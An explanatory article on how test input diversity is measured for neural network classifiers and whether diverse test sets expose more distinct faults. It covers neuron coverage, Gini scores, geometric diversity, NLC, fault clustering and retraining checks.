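# Test input diversity and the discovery of distinct faults in neural networks

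## Failures, faults and the cost of labels

Test input diversity is the degree to which the inputs in a test set differ from one another. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers try to avoid running essentially the same check twice. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, in the hope that varied tests will expose a wider range of defects. They disagree about how far this holds, and much of the disagreement comes from confusion about what counts as a defect.

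### Testing a classifier

Most of the research concerns classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, and most of it uses images. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 papers on choosing tests, 23 of which used image data.

A network consists of layers of computing units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights learned during training, and passes on the result. In an image classifier, the early layers detect edges and colours, and the later ones combine these into parts such as noses and wheels. The last layer produces one number per class, and a function called softmax converts those numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

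A tester runs the trained network (the model under test) on inputs it was not trained on and compares each prediction with a label, the correct answer supplied by a person. A prediction that differs from its label is a misprediction. MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, comes with 60,000 labelled images for training and 10,000 for testing, so anyone can compute a model's misprediction rate on it in minutes.

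Outside benchmarks, test inputs often have no labels. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) describes two common cases. A company moves a model to a new setting and wants to know how it performs on the data there, or it buys a model from a third party and has only its own users' data to test it on. In both cases, inputs are plentiful but unlabelled. The tester also cannot check outputs against a specification, as with conventional software, because no explicit rules exist for telling a cat from a dog.

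### What a correct answer costs

Labelling everyday photographs takes little skill but a great deal of labour. More than 49,000 workers in 167 countries spent about nine years labelling ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures, according to *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019). Other labels need one or more experts. A rule-based program extracted the labels for CheXpert, a public set of 224,316 chest X-rays, from radiologists' written reports (*VisualCheXbert*, 2021). For its separate test set of 500 studies, eight board-certified radiologists each judged every study for 14 possible findings, a total of 56,000 judgements. The majority vote of five radiologists serves as the correct answer (*Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, 2021).

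Even experts cannot always label an input quickly. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of malware, which even a security professional has trouble identifying without running the file in a sealed-off environment and watching what it does. Experts' time can also be expensive. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters in October 2026 were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to help train AI models. That work is broader than labelling test inputs, but it draws on the same kind of judgement.

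Testers choose which inputs to label from a test pool, a much larger collection that usually has no labels. The number of inputs they can label is their labelling budget. *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, by Hu, Guo and colleagues, reviews 90 papers on testing networks with little labelling effort.

Which inputs to label depends on the purpose, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish three: finding faults, estimating the model's accuracy on the whole pool, and picking examples for retraining. An accuracy estimate needs a small set that resembles the pool, while finding faults calls for a set with a much higher proportion of errors, which will make the model look worse than it is.

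*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule for when to stop labelling. If a label costs *c* and an exposed error is worth *v*, labelling is worthwhile as long as the chance that the next label exposes an error is above *c*/*v*. With labels at $1 and errors at $20, the tester should stop once that chance falls to 5%. In one test pool of 10,000 small colour photographs, the model gets 1,196 wrong. Even labelling a random photograph from that pool has about a 12% chance of exposing an error, so it returns about $2.39 on average for each $1 spent.

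The rule credits the tester with $20 for every error, however, including the fortieth of the same kind. Few engineers would pay that.

### Ten failures, perhaps one fault

Suppose a network trained mostly on American handwriting misreads ten sevens written in the continental European way, with a short crossbar through the stem. The ten mispredictions are failures, and they may well share a single underlying cause, called a fault. The training data may have held too few crossed sevens, so that the network learned to treat the bar as evidence for some other digit. Adding crossed sevens to the training data might then fix all ten errors together. However, there may be more than one fault, because two of the ten sevens might also be faint or badly cropped, and the network might have misread those even without the bar.

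A programmer can trace a failure in conventional software to a faulty line of code, but nobody can identify which of a neural network's weights are responsible for a particular kind of misprediction. Researchers therefore estimate the number of faults, most often by sorting similar mispredicted inputs into fault clusters and counting each cluster as one fault.

Researchers use the word "fault" loosely. Shen and colleagues define a fault as any input that the model gets wrong, so they would count the crossed sevens as ten faults. Zhang and colleagues define it as the root reason for mispredictions, but they formally state the goal of fault finding as choosing the set of tests on which the model's accuracy is lowest, which amounts to finding as many mispredictions as possible. To address this mismatch, they also report the number of clusters. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) argue in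 *CAFD* that failure rates are a highly misleading way to compare methods of choosing tests, because two test sets can contain the same number of failures while one exposes many more faults than the other.

A drawing first published in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how a test set with more mispredictions can reveal fewer faults. It shows a test pool as dots on a plane, with similar inputs close together and mispredicted ones in red, and marks two subsets of equal size. In one, 70% of the inputs are mispredicted, but several of these nearly overlap. In the other, only 40% are mispredicted, and they lie well apart. *DeepGD*, a later paper by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, works through an example in which this more varied subset has ten inputs and the whole pool is assumed to contain four faults.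 The subset's four mispredictions each have a different cause, so together they expose all four faults. The crowded subset has seven mispredictions but may expose fewer faults.

The researchers chose the positions of the dots in this illustration rather than measuring them. The illustration assumes that inputs close together fail for the same reason and distant ones for different reasons, and the argument for diversity depends heavily on that assumption. It also treats all faults as equal. If one fault accounts for most of a model's errors in daily use, engineers may want to repair it before they look at three rare ones, but a count of distinct faults doesn't show how many errors each fault causes.

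### Inputs as points in a space

Calling two images "close together" requires a way to measure the distance between them. An MNIST digit is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, but comparing two digits pixel by pixel works badly. Shifting a 7 left by three pixels produces a large difference, even though any reader would call the two pictures the same.

Researchers therefore describe each input by its features, which are properties of its content. For a handwritten digit, these might be the slant, the thickness of the stroke and the length of any crossbar. The three numbers form a feature vector, which is a point in a three-dimensional feature space where crossed 7s cluster in one region and upright 1s in another.

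With 10,000 images, researchers use a feature extractor instead of measuring properties such as slant by hand. The extractor is usually a second network already trained on other images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues use VGG-16, a network of 16 weighted layers trained on ImageNet. They feed in each image, ignore the class VGG-16 would assign, and record the values just after the last layer that scans for visual patterns. When they estimate faults, this gives them 512 numbers per image. The individual numbers have no names, but together they can describe shapes and colours.

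Because the extractor is separate from the model under test, a tester can measure how varied a set is without running that model or seeing inside it. The separation is also a weakness, because VGG-16 learned from photographs and may place two images close together even when they differ in the detail that makes the model under test fail. A crossbar, for example, may barely change an image's position in a feature space learned for telling dogs from lorries.

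Other extractors arrange images differently. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use CLIP, a model that maps images and phrases into one space, so that a tester can find the phrases nearest to an image and use them to name what it contains.

A latent space also represents inputs as points, but here a tester can go from a point back to an input. It belongs to a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images from short lists of numbers. Any such list is a point in the space, and from it the model makes a picture that may never have been in the pool. A small step to a neighbouring point might tilt the digit a little or thicken its stroke. With a feature space testers choose among inputs that they already have, whereas a latent space lets them make new ones. Some of the new ones are useless: a point halfway between the fours and the nines can yield a squiggle that has no correct label.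 (Some papers also use "latent" for the inner values of any network, including a feature extractor.)

### Scores that need no labels

Without labels, a tester has to rank inputs by something other than whether the model gets them right. In 2017, Pei and colleagues introduced an early candidate, neuron coverage, by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests executes. Code coverage is little help with a neural network. In most of the systems they examined, a single random input executed all the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

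Neuron coverage is the number of neurons that at least one test in the set activates, divided by the number of neurons in the network. A neuron counts as activated when its output is above a chosen threshold *t*:

coverage(T) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds *t* for some test in T) ÷ (number of all neurons)

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* requires a neuron to be activated by every test in the set, but the definition in words does not, and *RobOT* (2021) states the condition as at least one test. In an example from Pei and colleagues, a picture of a red car activates five of a small network's eight neurons at a threshold of 0, so coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. If a picture of a face then activates two of the remaining three, coverage rises to 7/8. A second, nearly identical picture of the red car would add nothing, which is why Zhang and colleagues class neuron coverage as a measure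 of diversity. Coverage depends on the threshold, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.5 and 0.75 as typical values. Computing it also requires access to the network's internals, which the buyer of a commercial model may not have.

The Gini score needs only the model's output probabilities. Feng and colleagues proposed it in *DeepGini* as a way of guessing which inputs a model will get wrong, on the reasoning that errors are likelier where the model gives similar probabilities to several classes. For an input to which the model assigns the class probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … , *p*ₙ,

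Gini = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

With two classes and an output of (0.9, 0.1), the Gini score is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. With (0.5, 0.5) it is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, the maximum for two classes. The maximum for ten classes is 0.9. The score is zero when one class has all the probability. It equals the chance that two classes drawn independently from the model's output probabilities would differ.

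To use the score, a tester runs the model on the whole pool, which costs very little compared with labelling, and labels the highest-scoring inputs first. This method ranks confident mistakes low. If the model gives a crossed seven a 99% probability of being a four and a 1% probability of being a seven, the score is about 0.02 and the image goes to the bottom of the list. The more important weakness here is that each input's score is independent of what the tester has already picked. If the model splits its probability evenly between four and seven on all ten crossed sevens, each scores 0.5, so they appear together in the ranking and the tester pays for ten labels to find one fault.

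### The two questions

A test set chosen for variety should not contain ten crossed sevens. The main question is whether a more diverse set reveals more distinct faults for the same number of labelled inputs. The answer is not obvious, because selecting for diversity alone does not target errors. A model that is right 95% of the time handles most of the feature space correctly, so tests spread evenly across that space will mostly pass. Diversity may help only when combined with a score such as Gini, or it may add little once such a score is used.

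In *DeepGD*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues give less skew towards particular scenarios as a reason for wanting diverse tests. Whether diversity reduces skew depends on what the skew is measured against. If nine-tenths of a pool of road images were shot in daylight, a random sample of 100 will contain about ten night scenes. A set chosen for diversity will probably contain more of them, and more fog and snow too. The diverse set is better for a tester who wants to test every driving condition fairly, but the random sample is less biased for estimating how often the model will fail on an ordinary day's driving.

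## How the diversity of a test set is measured

To compare the diversity of two test sets, a tester needs a single number for each. Researchers compute that number in many ways, and the choice of measure can change which set is rated more diverse. Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared three measures that need only the inputs, not the model under test: geometric diversity, standard deviation and normalized compression distance. Neural Coverage instead uses the responses of the model's neurons.

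### Geometric diversity

Picture each feature vector as an arrow from the origin of the feature space. Two arrows form the sides of a parallelogram, three form the edges of a slanted box, and larger sets span the equivalent shape in more dimensions. Arrows that point in very different directions span a large volume, while arrows that nearly coincide span a thin sliver. Geometric diversity is the square of that volume:

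G(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

V is a matrix with one row per input and one column per feature, and Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. Each entry of V Vᵀ is the dot product of two inputs' vectors, and det is the determinant, a number computed from a square matrix. The measure comes from determinantal point processes, which draw random subsets in which similar items rarely appear together. Researchers have also used these processes to summarise documents and place sensors.

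For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the determinant is 1 − cos²θ. At 90 degrees the cosine is 0, so the score is 1. At 30 degrees cos²θ is 0.75, so the score is 0.25. If the tester adds a duplicate of either input, the score drops to 0 because the box has no thickness, however different the original two are. The score also drops to 0 if the tester adds a digit whose slant, stroke thickness and crossbar length all lie exactly halfway between those of two digits already in the set.

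Adding an input multiplies the geometric diversity score by the squared distance between its vector and the space that the other vectors span, so the score falls if that distance is below 1. For example, a single vector of length 1 has a score of 1, and adding a second vector of length 1 at 30 degrees to the first lowers the score to 0.25, even though two tests check more than one. Geometric diversity is therefore only useful for comparing sets of the same size.

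The score also depends on the lengths of the vectors. Doubling both vectors in the 30-degree pair raises its score from 0.25 to 4, four times the score of two perpendicular vectors of length 1. An image has a long vector when it produces high values on many features, so two similar images with long vectors can outscore two dissimilar images with short ones. Aghababaeyan and colleagues rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1, which stops a feature with a wide range from dominating but does not make the vectors equally long.

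In practice, Aghababaeyan and colleagues use the logarithm of the determinant, because the determinant, which is a squared volume, can become too large for a computer to store. A hundred perpendicular vectors of length 100 give a determinant of 10⁴⁰⁰, while a standard double-precision number stops at about 10³⁰⁸. The logarithm ranks sets in the same order but shrinks the gaps between them. *DeepGD* shows two sets of four handwritten digits, one of similar images with a score of 13.20 and one of varied images with a score of 18.28. If these are natural logarithms, the varied set's determinant is about 160 times as large. Duplicates make the determinant zero, which has no logarithm, so the researchers delete them before computing the score.

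Any set with more inputs than features scores zero, just as three arrows drawn on a flat sheet of paper enclose no volume. The 512 features that Aghababaeyan and colleagues use to estimate faults would therefore be too few for a set of 1,000 images. For larger sets, they propose using the deepest layer of the extractor that has enough features, since deeper layers capture more meaningful properties of an image.

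Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, show that the determinant can rise when two items become more alike. Their example has three items with pairwise similarities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 means identical, and a determinant of 0.278. Raising the lowest similarity to 0.3 increases the determinant to 0.312. This happens because the third item resembles both of the others, so when those two are far apart, it lies close to the plane they span and adds little volume. As they move closer together, the third item lies further from that plane.

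Mironov and Prokhorenkova checked 14 existing measures against three requirements. The score should rise whenever any two items move apart, it should be higher with a new item than with a duplicate in its place, and a tiny change in distances should not cause a sudden change in the score. None of the 14 measures met all three. They constructed two that do, but the computing time probably grows very quickly with the size of the set. They suggest that 100 items may still be manageable. That would be enough to score one finished test set, but a program that searches through thousands of candidate sets needs a much faster measure.

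Researchers also disagree about how to treat duplicates. *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (2026) proposes PLDiv, a measure that does not change when a set gains a copy of an item it already contains. This suits testing better than a score of zero, because a duplicate in a set of 100 tests wastes one label but does not stop the other 99 from exposing faults.

### Standard deviation

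The standard-deviation measure is simpler. For each feature *j*, the tester computes the standard deviation σⱼ across the *n* inputs, and then combines the results for all *m* features:

STD(S) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₘ²), where σⱼ² = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*v*ᵢⱼ − μⱼ)²

Here *v*ᵢⱼ is the value of feature *j* for input *i*, and μⱼ is that feature's average over the set. (Aghababaeyan and colleagues print the formula without the square on the deviation, but unsquared deviations would cancel to zero.) The number of features does not limit the size of the set, and duplicates need no special treatment.

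Because the measure records distance from the average, a set can score high without containing many different inputs. Suppose the only feature is the length of a seven's crossbar, scaled from 0 to 1. A set with sevens at 0, 0.02, 0.98 and 1 has two nearly identical plain sevens and two nearly identical crossed ones, and its standard deviation is 0.49. A set with sevens at 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 has four clearly different inputs but scores only 0.37. Aghababaeyan and colleagues acknowledge this flaw.

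The average distance between pairs of inputs, another popular measure, has a similar problem. Mironov and Prokhorenkova place 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. With four points stacked in each corner, the average distance is 0.91, the highest possible. Spreading the points evenly over the square lowers it to 0.71. The standard-deviation measure is also higher for the stacked arrangement, at 0.71 compared with 0.53. A tester who maximised either measure here would label 16 inputs but test only four distinct ones.

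### Compression distance

Normalized compression distance starts from the idea that two objects are similar if knowing one makes the other short to describe. In theory, the length of a description is the length of the shortest program that produces the object. No general method can compute that length, so researchers use the size of the data after compression by an ordinary program such as bzip2. For a set S,

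NCD₁(S) = (C(S) − smallest C(*s*)) ÷ (largest C(S without *s*))

where C is the compressed size and *s* is any one item in the set. Say that two images compress to 1,000 bytes each. If they are almost identical, they might compress together to 1,050 bytes, which gives (1,050 − 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 0.05. If they have nothing in common, the pair takes 2,000 bytes and scores 1. The final score is the highest value of this ratio for the set or any of its subsets, so adding a test never lowers it.

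Testers of conventional software have used this measure to choose varied inputs. It works on anything a computer can compress, including text and images.

### Checking the scores against class counts

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested the three measures on image sets whose variety they controlled. They drew 20 sets of 100 images, all from a single class such as deer, and scored them. Then they replaced half of each set with images from a second class, such as trucks, and scored the sets again. They kept adding classes, with equal numbers of images from each, until every set contained all ten. They used both CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and the MNIST digits.

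Geometric diversity rose with every added class on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Standard deviation also rose overall, but it dipped slightly at seven classes on MNIST and dipped between nine and ten classes on CIFAR-10. Compression distance did not rise consistently, and its average stayed between 0.9895 and 0.9913 regardless of the number of classes. It also took about an hour per set, whereas geometric diversity takes seconds. Computing it on raw MNIST images instead of extracted features gave similarly poor results, and the researchers dropped the measure.

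They suspect a poor match between the features and the compression program. The formula may also contribute, because it pushes the scores of large sets towards 1. Suppose the first of 100 images compresses to 1,000 bytes and each further image adds only 500, because half of its content is already in the earlier images. The ratio is then 49,500 ÷ 50,000, or 0.99. For 100 images with nothing in common it is 1, which is only 0.01 higher.

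The experiment assumes that a test set with more classes is more diverse. This is reasonable as a basic check, since a set of deer and trucks is more varied than a set of deer alone. However, the features came from VGG-16, which learned to tell kinds of objects apart, so a measure based on them should respond when new kinds appear.

Many of the differences that matter for finding faults occur within a class. Crossed and plain sevens have the same label, so a hundred sevens in twenty handwriting styles and a hundred near-copies of one seven both count as one class. The experiment did not test whether geometric diversity distinguishes such sets.

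Ordinary test sets also differ very little in class count. Only about one in 4,000 random samples of 100 images from the CIFAR-10 test set will be missing at least one class. When random sets differ in geometric diversity, the cause is almost always something else, such as the backgrounds or the poses of the animals. The experiment therefore gives little direct support for ranking such sets by geometric diversity, as researchers do when they look for correlations with faults.

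Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) nevertheless treat the result as settled in *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs*, citing it as showing that geometric diversity captures the actual diversity of an image set. They use geometric diversity to validate their own measure, concept-based diversity, which uses CLIP or a similar model to find the concepts that best describe each image and then scores the variety of concepts in the set. The two measures correlate strongly on three models with their image collections, and concept-based diversity is 2.5 to 35 times faster to compute. This agreement is some evidence that geometric diversity reflects more than the peculiarities of one feature extractor, but it does not show that either measure separates inputs that fail for different reasons.

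### Neural Coverage

Neuron coverage measures variety in the model's own neurons, so it doesn't need a separate feature extractor, but it can reach its maximum very early. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) report in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that, at an activation threshold of 0.2, the CIFAR-10 training images alone activate every neuron in ResNet50, so no further test can raise the score.

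Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, or NLC, which has no threshold. It uses the variance of each neuron's outputs across the test set and the covariance of each pair of neurons in the same layer. The covariance is positive when the two neurons' outputs tend to rise and fall together, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The score of a layer with *m* neurons is the sum of the absolute values of all these numbers, divided by *m*², and NLC is the sum of the layer scores. Yuan and colleagues interpret a higher NLC as a more diverse test set.

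Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that adding tests can lower this number. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the average is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) ÷ 4 = 62.5, even though the larger set still contains the original tests and the new ones may be interesting borderline cases. The standard-deviation measure has the same weakness, because inputs between two extremes reduce the average spread.

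Yuan and colleagues noticed the problem, so they update the score only when it rises. Kim and colleagues point out that this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come before +10 and −10, the variance rises from 25 to 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, the variance is 100, and the program discards the other pair. To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times. The lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. An error of this size could reverse the ranking of two sets with similar scores, but not of sets whose scores differ several times over.

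The seriousness of the fall from 100 to 62.5 depends on what the score is used for. Coverage is supposed to track progress, and another test cannot undo what earlier tests have exercised, so a score that falls is a poor measure of coverage. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues accept this and advise developers to push the value as high as they can. A measure of diversity does not have to rise with every test, and geometric diversity can fall too. Even so, few people would call a set with four different outputs less varied than one with two.

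Kim and colleagues also criticise the way NLC combines its parts. The last layer contributes more than 89% of the total for every model they examined, so the score barely reflects the other layers. Within a layer, quite different patterns can have the same sum. They give an example of two patterns among three neurons, both with a sum of 16. One pattern links the first neuron to the second and the second to the third. The other links only the first and third, but more strongly.

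Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which is 56 for the chain of links and 48 for the single strong link. Like geometric diversity, this is a kind of squared volume, but its matrix has a row for each neuron instead of each input, so the set has a minimum size instead of a maximum. For a layer of 512 neurons, the determinant is zero unless the set has at least 513 tests, so the measure would not work for a small labelling budget. They also note that it takes a lot of computation and does not solve the problems of falling scores and a missing maximum score.

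### Test suites assumed to be less diverse

To show that NLC measures diversity, Yuan and colleagues needed test sets with a known ranking. They took 100 images from a test set and made copies with random noise, faint enough to leave the pictures recognisable. One set of copies was as large as the original test set and another was ten times as large. They assumed that the original was the most diverse, followed by the larger set of copies. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the scores added to those already reached by the training data were as follows:

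| Test set | Images | Different source images | Neuron coverage added (percentage points, threshold 0.75) | NLC added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.15 | 1.03 |
| Large set of noisy copies | 100,000 | 100 | 4.54 | 0.47 |
| Small set of noisy copies | 10,000 | 100 | 2.52 | 0.05 |

NLC followed the assumed ranking, but neuron coverage did not. Most of the other coverage measures also gave the highest score to the largest set. Yuan and colleagues concluded that those measures respond to the number of inputs rather than their diversity.

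Kim and colleagues reply that "coverage cannot be equated to diversity". A set of only strange road scenes could be highly varied and still leave ordinary driving untested, so its coverage might rightly be low. They also question the ranking, because diversity depends on where one measures it. Two pictures that look the same to a person can produce very different neuron outputs in a network. This happens with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered almost invisibly to fool a model.

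They support this with counterexamples on CIFAR-10. They sorted the full test set into 100 clusters by neuron activations, took the image nearest the centre of each cluster, and made noisy copies of these images. They then compared the distribution of activations in the copies with that in the full test set, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.00008 for these copies and 0.00006 for copies of 100 randomly chosen images. Only copies of 100 images from a single cluster differed markedly, with a divergence of 0.0114. By this measure, noisy copies of 100 images can reproduce most of the variety in a test set of 10,000.

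In another check, Kim and colleagues grouped the test set into 40 clusters in a compressed space and counted how many clusters a given set of images covered, a simple form of latent-space coverage. Forty images, one from each cluster, were enough to cover all of them.

The ranking changes with the measure, but these results do not show that noisy copies are as good as new photographs. The divergence compares overall distributions of activations, and a small sample can match a large population's distribution while containing far less variety. The 40-cluster score is the same for a set with one image per cluster as for a set with 250 per cluster. A rare fault that affects only a handful of the 10,000 photographs could easily be absent from the 100 that Yuan and colleagues copied, and adding random noise to those 100 would be unlikely to reveal it.

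Kim and colleagues also challenged a ranking of test sets based on their ability to reveal faults. Yuan and colleagues had altered 1,000 test images with adversarial noise too weak to change the model's predictions, and assumed that the full test set should score higher. Kim and colleagues built a similar set and tried it on 101 mutants, which are copies of a model with deliberately introduced defects. A test set "kills" a mutant when it exposes the defect. The altered images killed 46 mutants and the original test set killed 44. This refutes a strict ranking, though the difference is small. The original assumption also rested partly on the full test set being larger, which may not be true in this comparison because Kim and colleagues describe altering the test set itself instead of a tenth of it.

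Aghababaeyan and colleagues also found evidence that coverage and diversity are different properties. They compared geometric diversity with seven coverage measures, not including NLC, on random test sets of several sizes. Only 13 of the 175 combinations of coverage measure, model and set size showed a statistically significant positive correlation. A tester who picks images whose VGG-16 features vary widely should not expect them to activate more of the neurons in the model under test.

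## How distinct faults are counted

Whether diversity appears to help depends on what researchers count. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between a test set's diversity and its misprediction rate. They then reported a correlation between diversity and the number of fault clusters, but the value of that result depends on how well the clusters represent distinct faults.

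### From mispredictions to fault clusters

Aghababaeyan and colleagues start by running the trained network on its test and training images and keeping every image it gets wrong. They include the training images only to make the groups easier to find. For LeNet-5, a small network that classifies MNIST digits, this gives 1,215 misclassified test images and 8,055 misclassified training images.

VGG-16 then converts each image into 512 numbers. The researchers append two more, one for the true class and one for the class that the model predicted, making 514. For a crossed seven that the model classifies as a four, the two extra numbers stand for "seven" and "four". Only the predicted class comes from the model under test.

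Storing each class as one number makes the distance between classes depend on how they are numbered. CIFAR-10 numbers its ten classes alphabetically, from 0 for airplanes to 9 for trucks. If the researchers used those numbers, cats (3) are closer to deer (4) than to dogs (5), but these distances are unrelated to why a network confuses the classes.

Points in a 514-dimensional space are so thinly spread that a clustering program has trouble separating them into groups. The researchers therefore first reduce the number of dimensions with a program called UMAP, which links each point to its nearest neighbours and then places all the points in a space with far fewer dimensions, keeping linked points close together. They preferred UMAP to principal component analysis, which is older and handles curved patterns in the data poorly, and to t-SNE, which is slower and mainly useful for drawing data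 in two or three dimensions.

Finally, a program called HDBSCAN looks for regions where the points are dense, with sparser regions between them. Each dense region becomes a cluster, whatever its shape. HDBSCAN labels the points in sparse regions as noise, and the researchers discard them. Each cluster counts as one fault, and a test set exposes that fault if it contains at least one image from the cluster. The method gave between 85 and 187 faults per model:

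| Images | Model | Mispredicted test images | Noise among them | Fault clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 1,215 | 58 | 85 |
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 1,542 | 72 | 137 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | LeNet-4 | 1,157 | 101 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12-layer network | 1,707 | 56 | 187 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 1,384 | 78 | 177 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | LeNet-5 | 3,009 | 213 | 147 |

This works out at about 7 to 19 mispredicted test images per cluster, depending on the model.

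Both programs have settings that someone must choose. UMAP needs to know how many neighbours to link and how tightly it may pack the points, and HDBSCAN needs a minimum cluster size. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried more than 500 combinations for each model and set of images, and chose among them using two measures of cluster quality. One is the Silhouette score. For each image, it compares the average distance *a* to the rest of its own cluster with the average distance *b* to the nearest other cluster:

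Silhouette = (*b* − *a*) ÷ (the larger of *a* and *b*)

An image with *a* = 2 and *b* = 8 scores 0.75. The other measure, DBCV, is high when clusters are dense and the space between them is nearly empty. Both measures range from −1 to 1. The final clusters had Silhouette scores of 0.64 to 0.75 and DBCV scores of 0.53 to 0.74. The researchers also drew a heatmap of the features in each cluster, with one row per image, and saw a common pattern in most of them.

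High scores mean that the groups are compact and well separated, but the images in a group may still fail for different reasons. Photographs of cats and lorries that a network classifies correctly would also form good clusters.

### The fault detection rate

In *DeepGD*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues turn the number of clusters into a score for a test set S, the fault detection rate:

FDR(S) = |F_S| ÷ min(|S|, |F|)

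Here |F_S| is the number of faults the set exposes, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and |F| is the number of faults in the pool. Each input belongs to at most one cluster, so the denominator is the largest number of faults a set of this size could expose.

Two examples show how the rate works for a pool with four faults. The first is the varied ten-input subset from the drawing of dots. It exposes all four faults, so its rate is 4 ÷ min(10, 4) = 100%, even though the model gets six of the inputs right. The second is a set of three inputs, two of which the model mispredicts because of the same fault. Its rate is 1 ÷ min(3, 4) = 33%, even though two-thirds of its tests fail.

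The rate is only useful for comparing sets of the same size. For example, the 12-layer network has 187 clusters, and a set of 100 images that exposes 60 faults scores 60 ÷ 100, or 60%. If the tester labels another 100 images and the total rises to 100 faults, the score falls to 100 ÷ 187, or 53%. Computing the rate also requires labels for the entire pool, because |F| is otherwise unknown, so researchers can use it in benchmark experiments but a tester who can label only part of the pool cannot.

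### Checking clusters by retraining

If a cluster represents one fault, fixing that fault should correct the network's errors on the whole cluster. For example, training the network on most of a cluster of crossed sevens should teach it to read the rest, but should help much less with a cluster of smudged threes.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this on the two CIFAR-10 models. They added a random 85% of the images in a cluster to the original training data and retrained the model. Then they measured its accuracy on the remaining 15% of that cluster and on all the other clusters. They did this five times for each cluster and averaged the results. The original model's accuracy on all of these images is zero, because it mispredicted every one.

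Zhang and colleagues repeated the check in 2026 on a wider range of data: MNIST digits, Udacity road images, Android apps from AndroZoo, and IMDb film reviews. They replaced VGG-16 with feature extractors suited to each kind of data and found the clusters with DBSCAN, a predecessor of HDBSCAN.

| Study | Data | Clusters in the check | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
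|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 10 largest | 66.64% | 27.74% |
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 10 largest | 69% | 29.80% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MNIST digits | 3 at random | 67% | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Udacity road images | 3 at random | 87% | 19% |
| Zhang and colleagues | AndroZoo apps | 3 at random | 81% | 32% |
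| Zhang and colleagues | IMDb reviews | 3 at random | 79% | 16% |

(The ten results listed for the 12-layer network actually average 64.64%, so the published 66.64% is probably a misprint.)

The gap is large in every row, which is good evidence that the clusters are related to how the models fail. It also held for all ten clusters on both CIFAR-10 models, where accuracy was at least 55% on the rest of a cluster and averaged at most 31% on other clusters.

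However, the check covers only ten clusters, about one in 19 of the 12-layer network's total. The researchers picked the largest because many of the others were too small to split; 15% of a seven-image cluster is a single image. Zhang and colleagues avoided the bias towards large clusters by choosing at random, but they tried only three per dataset, each time on one model. Their results also varied, with retraining fixing 98% of the held-out reviews in one IMDb cluster and 56% in another. They conclude from these results that each cluster represents a unique fault, but twelve clusters are too few to establish this.

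A more serious problem is that the check could easily miss a fault that the program has split in two. Suppose the crossed sevens end up in two clusters, one with thin strokes and one with thick strokes. Retraining on the thin ones would fix most of the remaining thin ones and probably most of the thick ones too. But the check averages the results over all the other clusters. If one of the 186 other clusters improves to 70% while the rest stay at 27.5%, the average rises to just 27.7%. Both clusters of sevens would pass the check, and the method would count two faults instead of one. Comparing each cluster with its nearest neighbour would better test whether the two are distinct.

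Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that the other clusters improve because fixing one fault partly fixes related ones. The improvement could also occur because retraining changes some of a network's answers, whatever the new images are. Retraining without any images from the clusters would show how much of the 28% to 30% comes from this second effect.

The researchers describe the check as indirect and say there is no direct way to find out how accurate the fault count is.

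### Do diversity and clusters share the same features?

Aghababaeyan and colleagues use VGG-16 features both to measure how diverse a test set is and to cluster mispredictions into faults. *DeepGD* does the same. A diverse set might therefore cover more clusters simply because both measurements use the same features.

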